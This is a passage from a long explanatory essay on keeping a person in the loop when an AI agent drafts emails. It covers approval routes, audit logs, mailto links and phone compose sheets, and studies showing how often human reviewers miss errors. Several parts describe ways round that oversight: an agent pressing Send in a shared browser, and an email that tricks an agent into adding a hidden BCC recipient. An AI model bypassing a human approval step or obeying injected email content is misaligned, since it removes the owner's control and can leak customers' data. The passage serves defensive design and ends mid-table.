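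The owner should be able to override some checks but not others. AgentMail blocks any message to an address outside the permitted list, even if a person has approved it. This protects against a careless approval, but it would also stop the shop from answering a new customer until somebody added the address. The agent must not be able to edit the list. A developer could make the limits on volume and attachments absolute, let the owner override the recipient check, and record each override.

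### Who may approve, and for how long

A shop might let any employee approve a reply about opening hours but require the owner to approve refunds. The route should enforce these rules using its own list of approvers and their limits. It must also verify that each approval came from the person named on it.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) shows how an email agent might record such rules. In its example log, the approver is the person who started the task, and they must give approval "after email is generated". A language model then reads the log to decide whether the email exists yet. That seems an unnecessary risk, because the model could be wrong and the route already has the message's state. A model might usefully add a warning or hold a message back, but it shouldn't be able to release one.

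Approvals also need to expire. LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer to an interrupt, so the developer has to add any time limit. Vance describes a reviewer who opens a draft at 11:30, goes to lunch and approves it at one o'clock. By then, the customer has written twice more and a colleague has replied. The workflow resumes from its saved state and sends the outdated draft.

Vance's remedy is to compare the draft's timestamp with that of the latest change to the customer's record, and to write a new draft if the record has changed since. The route should make this comparison when the owner approves a message and again just before sending it. A time limit is still useful, because an offer can go out of date even if the record stays the same. The right limit depends on the message. A few hours might suit a refund, while a meeting reminder is useless once the meeting has begun.

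The route should notify the owner when a message expires, and warn her beforehand if the message has a deadline. Otherwise, an appeal against a tax bill could change from "awaiting decision" to "expired" while she assumed it had been sent.

### What the log should record

Each time a message changes state, the log should record the time, the person or program responsible, and the message's fingerprint. It should also keep every version of the text, the results of the checks, the idempotency key and the provider's response. Vance recommends recording what the AI wrote separately from what a person changed. He also suggests putting the same ticket number on the drafting and sending records, since hours may pass between the two steps.

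The fingerprint links each approval to one message. In Zheng and colleagues' deletion test, the records showed a valid approval and two deletions, and a reader had to compare them to see that the approval covered only one customer. In the shop's log, an email without an approval for its own fingerprint would stand out immediately.

The route should write "sending" to the log before it contacts the provider and "sent" only after the provider confirms. If the program crashes in between, the developer can see that the outcome is uncertain. If the route logged nothing until the end, a crash could leave an email in Joan's inbox and no record of it in the shop.

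The agent must not be able to change the log. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, forming a chain that breaks if an old entry is altered. Microsoft (2026) describes governance software for agents that keeps such a log. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate the chain, so the shop should regularly save the latest fingerprint somewhere else. The log also contains customers' letters and addresses, which the shop has to protect and eventually delete.

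The route can record when the owner opened a draft as well as when she approved it. A gap of two seconds would suggest that she didn't read the draft, but a longer gap wouldn't prove that she did.

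## Should a person send from a pre-filled compose window, or approve and let software send?

Letting software send after approval requires a credential that can send mail, a place to store approvals and somebody to maintain both. A pre-filled compose window requires none of these, because the shop's owner presses Send in her own mail program.

For one person who sends a few short replies a day, a pre-filled compose window is usually the better choice, because the agent's software then has no send access. A team that sends many messages, or must later show who approved what, is better off approving messages and letting software send them. A draft saved in the mailbox suits replies with attachments or a long history. But if the agent can control the screen where the compose window opens, the window no longer guarantees that a person sends the message.

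### How a mailto link works

The simplest way to open a pre-filled window is a mailto link, the kind that many websites put behind "email us". It can carry more than an address:

```
mailto:joan@example.com?subject=Your%20refund&body=Dear%20Joan,%0D%0AWe%20will%20refund%20$48.
```

The recipient comes first, a question mark starts the list of fields, and ampersands separate the fields. `%20` stands for a space and `%0D%0A` for a line break, because a link can't contain either directly.

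*The 'mailto' URI Scheme* (Duerst, Masinter and Zawinski, 2010), also known as RFC 6068, is the current standard for mailto links. A mailto link only makes the user's mail program create a message, which the user can edit, send unchanged or abandon, whereas an ordinary web link makes the browser contact a server immediately.

The standard's security section advises mail programs not to send a message pre-filled by a link until the user has seen it in full, including every field the link filled in, and approved it. It should also be clear to the user that they are about to send an email. These steps matter because a link's visible label can differ from its contents, so the user may not know what they have clicked on. The advice doesn't depend on the link's author being trustworthy, so it also suits messages drafted by an agent, which a stranger's email may have influenced.

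The advice uses "SHOULD NOT", which in internet standards allows exceptions, unlike "MUST NOT". A developer should therefore check that the owner's mail program opens a compose window and waits for the owner to send. Duerst and colleagues also encourage users to compare the address in the link with the "To" line. This comparison wouldn't have caught the shop's mistake, because both would have contained Joanne Pruitt's address.

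Mailto links can also add hidden recipients. The 1998 mailto standard prohibited BCC fields, but the 2010 version removed the ban. If an attacker used an email to trick the agent into adding an outside address as BCC, the owner would have to notice it in a field she may rarely look at. The program that builds the link can prevent this by filling in only the recipient, subject and text.

### What a mailto link can't carry

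The standard's text field was meant mainly for short messages that software would process, such as "subscribe" to join a mailing list, which explains several of its limits.

The text can't include bold type or other formatting, and the standard has no field for attachments. A link can include an In-Reply-To field, which identifies the message it answers and helps mail programs keep a conversation together, but only the subject and text fields are sure to work in every mail program. If the owner's program ignores In-Reply-To, Joan may receive the apology as a new conversation, without her complaint below it.

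Mail programs must also ignore any sender named in the link, so an agent can't choose the sending account. An owner with both a private address and a shop address therefore has to check which one she is using.

The standard sets no maximum length, but browsers and mail programs may. The link is longer than the message it carries because each space takes up three characters, and each line break or accented letter such as "é" takes up six. The spaces in a 300-word reply alone add about 600 characters. A developer should test the longest likely reply in the programs the owner uses, and save anything longer as a draft.

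Encoding mistakes can be harder to spot than a missing attachment. Suppose the agent writes "We will refund $48 & cancel your order" and its program puts the ampersand into the link unencoded. The mail program will treat the ampersand as the end of the text, so the owner will probably see only "We will refund $48". That looks complete, so she may send it without noticing that the cancellation is missing. Ordinary code should build the link from the finished fields and encode each one exactly once.

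Gmail and Outlook on the web also have their own compose links, which open a new message in the browser. These help an owner who has no mail program set up to handle mailto links. The mailto standard doesn't cover them, so each provider can choose the field names and change them later. The message is part of the web address, so the browser transmits it to the provider when the page opens and may keep it in its history. On a shared computer, the next user could find the reply to Joan there even if the owner never sent it.

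### Compose sheets on phones

Phones have a more capable version of the pre-filled window. On an iPhone, an app can open a compose sheet, a standard email window that appears within the app. Apple has offered it since iOS 3.0, which came out in 2009, so the idea of letting software write an email and a person send it is well established. Apple's *MFMailComposeViewController* describes how it works:

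1. The app checks that the phone has a mail account set up.
2. It fills in the recipients, subject, text and any attachments. The text can include formatting, and the app can suggest which of the user's addresses to send from.
3. It opens the sheet. From then on, the system ignores any attempt by the app to change the message, but the user can still edit it.
4. The user sends the message or cancels it.
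5. The app receives a result code and closes the sheet.

Step 3 helps protect the user because the app can't change the recipient while she is reading the text. Apple also prohibits developers from altering the sheet's structure.

An app that opens a pre-filled compose window gets little information about what happens to the message. Apple's *MFMailComposeResult* lists four possible results: the user cancelled, the user saved a draft, the message was added to the outbox, or something failed. The third result is called "sent", but the Mail app still has to send the message, and the user can delete it from the outbox first. Apple gives the app no way to check whether the message was sent. The result also doesn't show whether the user edited the message. If she corrects $480 to $48 before sending, the app gets the same result as if she had sent the wrong amount.

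Apple provides a similar sheet for text messages.

An Android app can use a request called an intent to open a new message in another app. The request can include recipients, a subject, text and attachments, according to the Android Developers documentation. A general request may also bring up messaging and social apps, so a developer who wants only email apps has to add "mailto:" to it. In the documentation's examples, the first app receives no result, so it can't detect whether the user cancelled.

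Android separates preparing a phone call from placing it. The `ACTION_DIAL` intent opens the phone app with the number filled in, and the user has to tap Call. An app needs a specific permission to use `ACTION_CALL`, which starts the call immediately.

### Google Play's limits on sending texts

Google restricts text messages more tightly. Under the rules in its *Preview* (2026), an app on Google Play can generally request permission to send texts only if the user has made it their default texting app or assistant, and it must stop using the permission if it loses that role. Google suggests that other apps use an intent to start a text message instead. It also recommends using an intent to share content with another app, which could let an agent prepare a public post without having access to the account.

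These rules show that a large platform can make pre-filled messages the normal option for most apps. They are weaker evidence for a human final step than they may seem, because they don't show that people notice errors in the messages. Google's stated aim is to protect users' privacy and data rather than to catch mistaken messages, and the same restrictions cover apps that read texts and call logs.

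Google may make exceptions and allow direct access for emergency alerts, hands-free use in vehicles and apps that automate tasks on a phone, if no other method would work. In an emergency, the person may be unable to press anything, and a driver shouldn't have to. XDA Developers' *Google’s restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions are forcing some apps to abandon* reported that the limits had led some apps to drop useful features. Tasker, an automation app, kept its access after Google added the exception for such apps, which XDA reported in January 2019.

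An AI assistant can still qualify for permission to send texts if the user makes it the default and Google approves the use. Google's rules therefore limit which apps can send texts but don't require a person to send each one.

### The three arrangements compared

In this table, "approve, then send" refers to the execution route, and the window column describes mailto links unless it mentions phones.

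| | Pre-filled window | Draft saved in the mailbox | Approve, then send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential needed | None for the window | Gmail: one that can also send. Outlook: one that can't | One that can send |
| What the person sees | The message in their own mail program | The same, once they open the draft | Whatever the approval page shows |
| Editing | Directly in the window | Directly in the draft | On the approval page, followed by a new approval |
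| Attachments | None through a link, possible on phones | Yes | Yes |
| Formatting | Plain text through a link, formatted text on an iPhone | Yes | Yes |
| Length | Depends on the browser and mail program | The mail provider's limits | The mail provider's limits |
| Threading | Unreliable | Reliable if software creates the draft as a reply | Reliable if software sends a reply |
| Scheduled sending | The person schedules it in their mail program | The same | Software can do it |
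| Bulk sending | One window at a time | One draft at a time | One approval can cover a batch |
| Knowledge of sending | None through a link, a result code on an iPhone | Software has to search the mailbox | The provider's response |
| Protection from duplicates | None, since each click opens a new copy | Little, since a person can send two similar drafts | Message states and idempotency keys |
| Audit record | The copy in the Sent folder | The same, plus the agent's version if software kept it | Every version, approval and response |

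The credential row covers only what happens after the agent has written its reply. Before that, an agent that uses the compose window may still need read access to the mailbox.

Saved drafts work particularly well in Outlook, where the agent's credential doesn't need permission to send. Microsoft also lets software create a draft as a reply or a forward, which keeps the conversation together. It limits messages in S/MIME, a format for signed or encrypted mail, to 4 MB.

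One disadvantage of a saved draft is that software can change it before the person sends it, whereas an app can't change a message in Apple's compose sheet. Microsoft's planned limits on changing messages don't cover drafts, so the developer still has to end the agent's loop once the agent saves a draft.

A developer can also have software save a draft, then open it in a compose window for a person to send. OpenWork Labs' *Create an Outlook draft as the calling member* describes a request that creates a draft but never sends it. The response includes a link that a program can use to open the draft in the browser, where the owner sees the attachments, formatting and conversation in a familiar window. However, the document's example of an error lists the outcome as unknown and includes an instruction not to retry. The draft may already exist, so a second request could create a duplicate.

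### Finding out whether a message went out

If the shop's owner sends a saved draft herself, the agent's program needs another way to find out. If it has permission to read mail, it can search the Sent folder for a label in the message's header, as the execution route does. Checking whether the draft is gone isn't enough, because she could have deleted it. Searching by the draft's identifier may also fail, because Microsoft by default gives a message a new identifier when it moves to another folder.

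Software that sends the message gets an answer sooner, but that answer can mislead. When a program asks Outlook to create and send an email in one step, Outlook first saves the message in the Drafts folder. According to Microsoft, it then returns "202 Accepted" and completes most of the remaining steps afterwards. The response therefore confirms only that Outlook has accepted the request, and the message may not have been sent yet. Microsoft says successfully sent messages appear in Sent Items, so the program can check there for confirmation.

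Scheduled messages add a delay between approval and sending. Nylas stores them on its own systems and needs a credential that can send them at the scheduled time, even if the owner is asleep. She also might not find the waiting message in her drafts folder. If she schedules the message in her own mail program instead, the agent's software needs no such credential.

### The case for the window

The strongest reason to choose a pre-filled window is that it limits what can go wrong when software fails. With software that sends after approval, a thief might use its stolen credential to send messages, or a programming error might release a message that nobody approved. The program that opens a compose window cannot send anything, so an attacker who controls it can change the text or the recipient but still needs the owner to press Send.

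If the owner does nothing, a message in a pre-filled compose window stays unsent. A well-built approval system gives the same result, but a bug that treated a missing answer as approval would send the message. A bug in the agent's program could not trigger the send button in the owner's mail program, provided that the agent has no control over her screen.

The compose window also shows the owner the actual message, and her mail program sends what is on the screen, including any changes she makes. An approval page shows a copy, and its developer has to make sure the copy matches what the software will send. The owner already knows where her mail program puts the recipients, how to remove one and how to check an attachment, so she doesn't have to learn a new screen.

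But a compose window shows only the message. An approval page can also show Joan's complaint, her $48 order and the warning that the recipient didn't write the complaint. For the shop's mistake, a good approval page would probably help more than a compose window. The developer can get most of both benefits by showing the complaint and the warnings on one page, with a button that opens the reply in the owner's mail program.

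### The case against the window

A pre-filled window works best when the owner is at her desk. If the agent finishes twelve replies overnight, its program should keep them in a list and open each one in a pre-filled window when she clicks on it. If it left twelve windows open for her to find in the morning, she might close one by mistake or lose the text in a browser crash.

The list also needs to allow for repeated clicks. Each click opens a new message, and the link keeps no record of earlier clicks. If the owner sends a reply, gets interrupted and clicks the same link an hour later, Joan may receive the apology twice. The program can mark the reply as "opened", but it can't reliably mark it as "sent" unless it checks the Sent folder.

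Sending from pre-filled compose windows is tedious for large batches. A shop owner with fifty appointment reminders would have to open fifty windows and send each message. She could put all fifty customers in the BCC field of one message, but only if they can all receive the same text. Duerst and colleagues note that mailto links have no way to substitute variables, so a single link can't insert each customer's name and appointment time. With approve-then-send, she can review the fifty messages on one page and approve them together.

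An organisation also loses much of its record of what happened. Suppose an employee sends a customer the wrong price and says the agent wrote it. The Sent folder contains the final message, but not the agent's draft or the employee's changes. Automatically archiving all outgoing mail preserves the final text even if the employee deletes it, but the company still needs its own copy of the agent's draft and a way to match it to the sent message.

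The organisation also can't check the final text before it goes out. The agent's program can run its checks only before the window opens, so they won't cover a different amount that the employee types afterwards. The execution route's checks would, because the last one runs just before sending.

A compose window doesn't ensure that the owner reads the draft. If the last forty replies were correct, she may press Send on the next one as automatically as she would press Approve. Editing is easier in a compose window, but she will only change the $480 if she notices it.

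### When the agent can press Send

The case for a pre-filled compose window depends on a person clicking Send. An agent that shares a browser where the owner is logged in to her email can open the compose link and click Send itself.

The mailto standard's security advice doesn't prevent this. The mail program shows the full message and asks for approval, and the agent approves it by clicking. Another confirmation box on the same screen wouldn't help, because the agent could click that too. The message would appear in the Sent folder like any other, so the owner might later assume that she or an employee had sent it.

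Android's Accessibility API lets an app read the screen and operate other apps, which can help people with disabilities use their phones. Google's *Preview* (2025) announced a clearer rule that apps can't use it to start, plan and carry out actions autonomously. The rule took effect on 28 January 2026. Google's reasons were that such apps could change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act "without the user's knowledge or consent".

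That reasoning applies to any agent that clicks Send for someone who thinks they still have the final decision. The rule itself covers only one interface for apps on Google Play, so it doesn't stop an agent from operating a browser on a laptop.

The most reliable solution is to open the compose window somewhere the agent can't reach. The agent can run on a server, or in a separate browser with no access to the mail account, and pass the finished link to the owner's phone, where she opens it in her own mail app. This also works for a desktop agent, as long as it can't control the phone from the computer.

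A developer could instead suspend the agent's control of the browser while the window is open and restore it afterwards. This is less reliable, because the owner might still have the message open in another tab when the agent resumes. Instructing the agent never to press Send is even less reliable.

If the agent and the owner must share a screen, the shop can ask for something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint or a code from the owner's phone. Ordinary mail programs don't usually ask for this with each message, so the shop would need to build it into the software that sends approved messages. Approval on the owner's phone would then involve a person more reliably than a compose window on the agent's screen.

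Official forms pose the same problem. A tax office's website has no equivalent of a mailto link, so an agent that fills in a return usually works on the page with the Submit button. It is safer for the agent to prepare the answers in a document and for the owner to copy them into the form herself. This takes longer, and she may make copying errors, but the agent never needs access to a page where it could file the return.

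### Which arrangement suits which shop

A sole trader who answers ten customers a day in plain text should probably use the pre-filled window. She already knows what she has sent, so she needs a separate record less, and she doesn't have to protect a credential that can send messages. If she works mainly on her phone, an app with a compose sheet also lets her include attachments.

A bookkeeper who sends invoices would do better with saved drafts. Each email needs the right attachment and often belongs to a long conversation, and mailto links handle both badly. Outlook's permissions can stop the agent from sending these drafts. On Gmail, that takes a separate service that only saves drafts. The service is worth building if the agent handles sensitive accounts, but it may be too much work for occasional invoices.

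Approve-then-send makes more sense for a support team with a shared inbox. Several people may work on the same complaint, a manager may need to approve large refunds, and the team has to know which customers are still waiting. The software that sends the messages can enforce the refund approvals and prevent two employees from answering the same customer separately. Approve-then-send also suits appointment reminders that have to go out at a set time, when nobody may be available to press Send.

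A business can use different arrangements for different kinds of message. For example, software could send reminders after someone approves them, while the owner personally sends every email that promises money. The business should then keep the credential for reminders where the agent can't use it to send a refund promise.

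## Do people catch the errors in drafts they are asked to send?

People miss many of the errors in drafts they are asked to send. In the experiment closest to the shop owner's task, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed about two thirds of the drafts that contained errors. In a much larger study by Anthropic, paid testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared among routine ones. A human final step still stops some errors, and people often reject an agent's proposal when the proposal gives them something substantial to judge. But the owner can't assume a message is right just because she pressed Send herself.

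*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of what goes wrong between people and agents, distinguishes errors that nobody notices from errors that somebody notices too late to stop. A draft waiting in a folder gives the owner time to stop an error, but she still has to notice it. In one unnoticed error, Lovable's app-building agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have kept out, and the faulty check ended up in more than 170 apps.

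### Doctors who review AI-drafted replies

Many patients can write to their doctors through a website called a patient portal, and some hospitals now have a language model draft the replies. The doctor can send the draft, edit it or ignore it. This is the best-studied case of people sending messages that software drafted.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics of a hospital system around Baltimore and Washington, and gave each of them 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The researchers then checked each doctor's edits to see whether the doctor had corrected the errors before "sending" the reply.

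In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts and missed, on average, 66.6 per cent of the four that contained errors. Only one doctor corrected all four. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 doctors, so one unusually subtle error can't explain the result. In a survey, 90 per cent of the doctors nevertheless called the drafts trustworthy, and 75 per cent called them safe to use.

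The study was small, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. A doctor who knew the patient might have spotted more errors. Some errors counted as missed may have been noticed but judged too minor to correct. But the task was probably easier than daily work in some ways. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so a careful reader would soon have had reason for suspicion. Doctors in a clinic also have other patients to see.

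Suppose the shop's owner caught errors as well as the average doctor. If 2 per cent of the agent's drafts are wrong and the shop sends fifty replies a day, her review would reduce the wrong messages sent from one every day to about two every three days. That is a real improvement, though perhaps less than she expects from reading every reply.

### How a draft changes the reply

A draft can also influence what a person decides to say. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study at a Boston hospital. Six cancer doctors each answered 26 messages from invented patients, first without help and then by editing drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4 until they were fit to send.

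The doctors judged that sending the draft unedited posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1 per cent) and a risk of death in one (0.6 per cent). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong or unclear about how urgent the patient's problem was. A reader who checks each statement for medical accuracy could miss such a mistake, because every statement might be true.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in for an examination, and more likely to explain the condition or suggest what patients could do at home. The edited replies were much closer to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies.

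Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own. In support, they note that the doctors agreed with each other more when they worked from drafts. Agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of that rise would have happened anyway, since two people who edit the same text usually end up with similar versions. A 34-word reply also has little room for explanations that a doctor might have included. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the replies got better or worse. The missing instructions to come in are more worrying, because people editing a draft look mainly at what is there. If the shop's agent leaves out that Joan Pruitt must return the goods before she gets her $48, nothing on the screen will look wrong.

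### The time that checking takes

Some of the first research on AI-drafted replies in doctors' inboxes came from teams led at Stanford (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*) and the University of California San Diego (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*). By 2025, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* had counted 35 studies of such replies. In real clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they did use. Many felt less burdened, but the measured time savings were inconsistent.

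Doctors may leave drafts unused for reasons other than errors, so low use doesn't quite show that they read the drafts critically and throw out the bad ones. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York for most of a year and found that they used 19.4 per cent of drafts. But the system drafted a reply to every message, and 80 per cent of the messages got no response. Some of those drafts may have been ignored because the patient only wrote "thank you" and didn't need a reply.

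Use was higher in the Dutch hospital studied in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, where clinicians started from the draft for 58 per cent of messages. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, they kept about 86 per cent of it. They wrote faster when they started from a draft than when they started from scratch, but spent longer reading before they acted, so the total time was roughly two and a half minutes in both cases.

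NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, but warns that the mental effort of reviewing may cancel it out. A July 2026 Dartmouth study compared AI drafts with real replies from a set of 146,000 messages and found that doctors could need longer to edit a draft than to write their own reply, C4TBH reports. Drafts from the models tested, which included Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, often added errors and unnecessary detail and failed to ask the patient relevant questions.

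The Dartmouth team measured how closely each draft matched what a doctor would write, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (2026). This measure may overstate how much editing the drafts need, because a doctor can send a good draft that differs from the reply she would have written.

Savings this small can discourage careful review. If the shop's owner takes 30 seconds to open Joan's order, one proper check takes longer than the 20-second saving that NYU Tandon reports. An owner who adopted the agent to save time then always has a reason to skip the check, and on most days nothing will go wrong when she does.

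### Programmers who approve commands

When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, users approve 97 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading.

A high approval rate alone can't show that people approve commands without reading them, because most commands are probably harmless and a careful person would approve them too. Imagine two users who each see 1,000 approval prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands. One reads every prompt and rejects all ten dangerous commands, plus 20 harmless ones that she would rather do differently. The other reads nothing and rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97 per cent, but the careless user will most likely stop none of the dangerous commands. A researcher can't tell the two users apart without knowing which commands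 should have been rejected.

The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, a much higher rate than for commands. They may reject a plan for reasons of taste, so the figure doesn't measure errors caught. It does suggest that people who approve commands with little scrutiny will read and refuse a proposal that is worth discussing. An email to a customer probably falls somewhere between a command and a plan. It is easier to read than a command, but the owner has little to discuss in the fortieth refund notice of the week.

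Anthropic also ran an experiment with a known right answer. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no real effect.

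Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after fifty or more other prompts. An automated check built by Anthropic blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

Anthropic published these results to justify its upcoming switch from manual approval to the automated check as the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Programmers have more reason to read a command that would delete their own work, so the 13.6 per cent may well be too low for people in their own projects. It would also be a poor estimate for email, because many people who can't judge a shell command can judge an email. The drop during long sessions seems more likely to apply to email, since it concerns attention rather than programming.

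Real sessions offer some support. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, and people who keep manual approval on may do riskier work. The comparison also doesn't cover the far larger number of sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

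### What supervisors look at

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines how people supervise an agent when its mistakes don't show. In a preliminary study of 12 people, participants accepted plausible results without evaluating them properly and realised this only afterwards. In the main experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or subtly defective. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did, how their bodies responded and how well they thought they had supervised the agent.

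Participants who missed the less obvious defects were often highly confident. Some made only general checks, some never ran a test that could have revealed the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

The shop's owner could fail in each of these ways. She might reread the apology for tone and spelling without checking the sum. She might find Joanne Pruitt in the customer list, see that the address is genuine and feel reassured. Or she might open the order, see $48 and assume that the agent had added something for goodwill. Her confidence afterwards would not be evidence that the reply was right.

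People also vary in how closely they watch. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), people who work in software said their attention depended on how risky a task felt, how far they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. A catch rate measured on one afternoon may therefore not hold at the end of a long week, even for the same person and kind of message.

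People can help agents by contributing during a task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which agents performed better when they collaborated with a person. A collaborator can supply a missing fact before the agent builds on a wrong one. If the agent had asked the shop's owner which of the two Pruitts had complained, she could have answered in a second. A finished letter to Joanne doesn't show her that the agent had to choose between them.

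### Invented cases in court filings

An incident from legal practice shows that errors can pass a human final step. In 2023, a judge in New York punished two lawyers for a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). A person had to file that brief and could have looked up the cases first.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin says his database mostly leaves out cases where one side merely accused the other of this. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

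Charlotin doesn't think that is very many. The database records only failures that a court noticed and wrote about. It doesn't count people who found a false citation in an AI-written brief and removed it, so it can't be used to calculate how often people catch these errors.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes this largely to better AI tools, which would mean that drafts contain fewer errors, not that people check them more carefully.

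Part of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. The database held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the four quarterly figures for 2026 from the current total leaves 944. If those figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin has added more than 200 decisions from before 2026 since December, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

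Many of the people involved had no legal training. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which found that 60 per cent of the American cases involved people representing themselves. They may not know that a language model can invent a case, or where to look one up, which would leave them unable to check a draft before filing it.

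Lawyers can catch errors in the documents they sign, but some don't, so a signature doesn't guarantee that the signer has checked the text. Ohio's highest court has indefinitely suspended a lawyer who cited four nonexistent cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland, according to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026). The court also found that she had made false statements to a judge about where the cases came from, so carelessness was only part of her misconduct.

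The Ohio lawyer had also misrepresented seven real cases. A quick check that each case existed would catch invented cases but miss these seven, because someone has to read the judgment to find a wrong description. In LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent were wrong descriptions of real ones and 20 per cent were false quotations.

### Three approvals at Citibank

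In August 2020, Citibank was supposed to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Because the loan was being restructured, the bank's staff also had to process principal that was meant to stay inside the bank. Instead, the payment software sent that principal, $893,944,008.52, to 315 lender accounts along with the interest, according to BTW Media.

The software was conventional and no AI drafted the payment, but three people had to handle it before it left: one entered it, one checked it and one approved it. All three believed that selecting a field labelled "principal" was enough to send the principal to an internal account, but the instructions required them to set three fields. The last warning on the screen didn't show the total or say that principal would leave the bank.

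Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three people misses two thirds of errors, as Biro's doctors did. If their misses were unrelated, an error would get past all three about 30 per cent of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). But the second and third will catch nothing the first missed if all three share the same false belief about the screen. At the shop, an employee who checks the $480 reply against the agent's summary will approve it for the same reason the owner did.

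Some lenders refused to return the money, arguing that the bank had paid exactly what Revlon owed them. A judge agreed in February 2021, but an appeal court ruled for the bank in September 2022 because it had paid the debt three years before it was due (*Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer*, Insurance Journal, 2022). A single line showing the total might have stopped the payment and prevented the two-year dispute.

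### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* illustrates it with an experiment by Lyell and colleagues on software that advises clinicians. The error rate was 86.6 per cent when the software's advice was wrong and 58.8 per cent when it was right. These figures alone don't show how people would have done without advice, so we can't use them to separate the effect of the software from the difficulty of the task.

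The bias is understandable, because if 98 of every 100 drafts are right, an owner who trusts them all is right 98 times and saves a lot of work. Fluent writing adds to the trust, although it is a poor sign of accuracy. The letter that promises $480 would read just as well if it promised $48. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a small study in which health professionals rated replies from GPT-3.5 as more readable and empathetic than those of doctors, but found no significant difference in accuracy.

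Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A person who has clicked Approve forty times mostly recognises the box by its shape instead of reading it. Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Unlike automation bias, habituation doesn't require trust in the machine, so an owner who thinks the agent is unreliable can still click Approve out of habit.

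Rare errors are harder to find, even for someone who is looking for them. Psychologists have seen this in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. When few images contain a weapon, people miss a larger share of the weapons because they stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. Some errors in drafts are rarer still. The systematic review describes a test in which GPT-4 answered messages about teenage patients, some of them sent by a parent. GPT-4 disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, so a doctor could read a hundred of those drafts without seeing one such disclosure.

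Researchers haven't separated these causes well. Anthropic's testers may have blocked fewer commands late in a session because they had stopped reading, because they had come to expect no danger after fifty harmless prompts, or because they were tired. If Anthropic didn't randomize when each tester saw the dangerous command, those who reached a fiftieth prompt may also have been hastier from the start. Neither Anthropic nor Biro and colleagues varied how often errors occurred, so we can only infer from other tasks how the rarity of errors affects people who review drafts.

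If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve, they will contribute less as models get better. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 drafts, an agent gets 40 wrong and its owner catches half, so 20 bad messages go out. A better agent gets 10 wrong, but the owner has grown used to good drafts and catches only a fifth, so 8 go out. Customers are better off, but the owner still reads 1,000 drafts and stops 2 bad ones instead of 20.

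### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Designers have suggested many ways to help reviewers. Few have faced a test in which somebody planted errors and counted how many people caught.

| Remedy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| An automated check of each action | Tested on commands: 89% blocked, against 13.6% by people |
| Fewer prompts | Indirect: people blocked 17% early in a session and 5% late |
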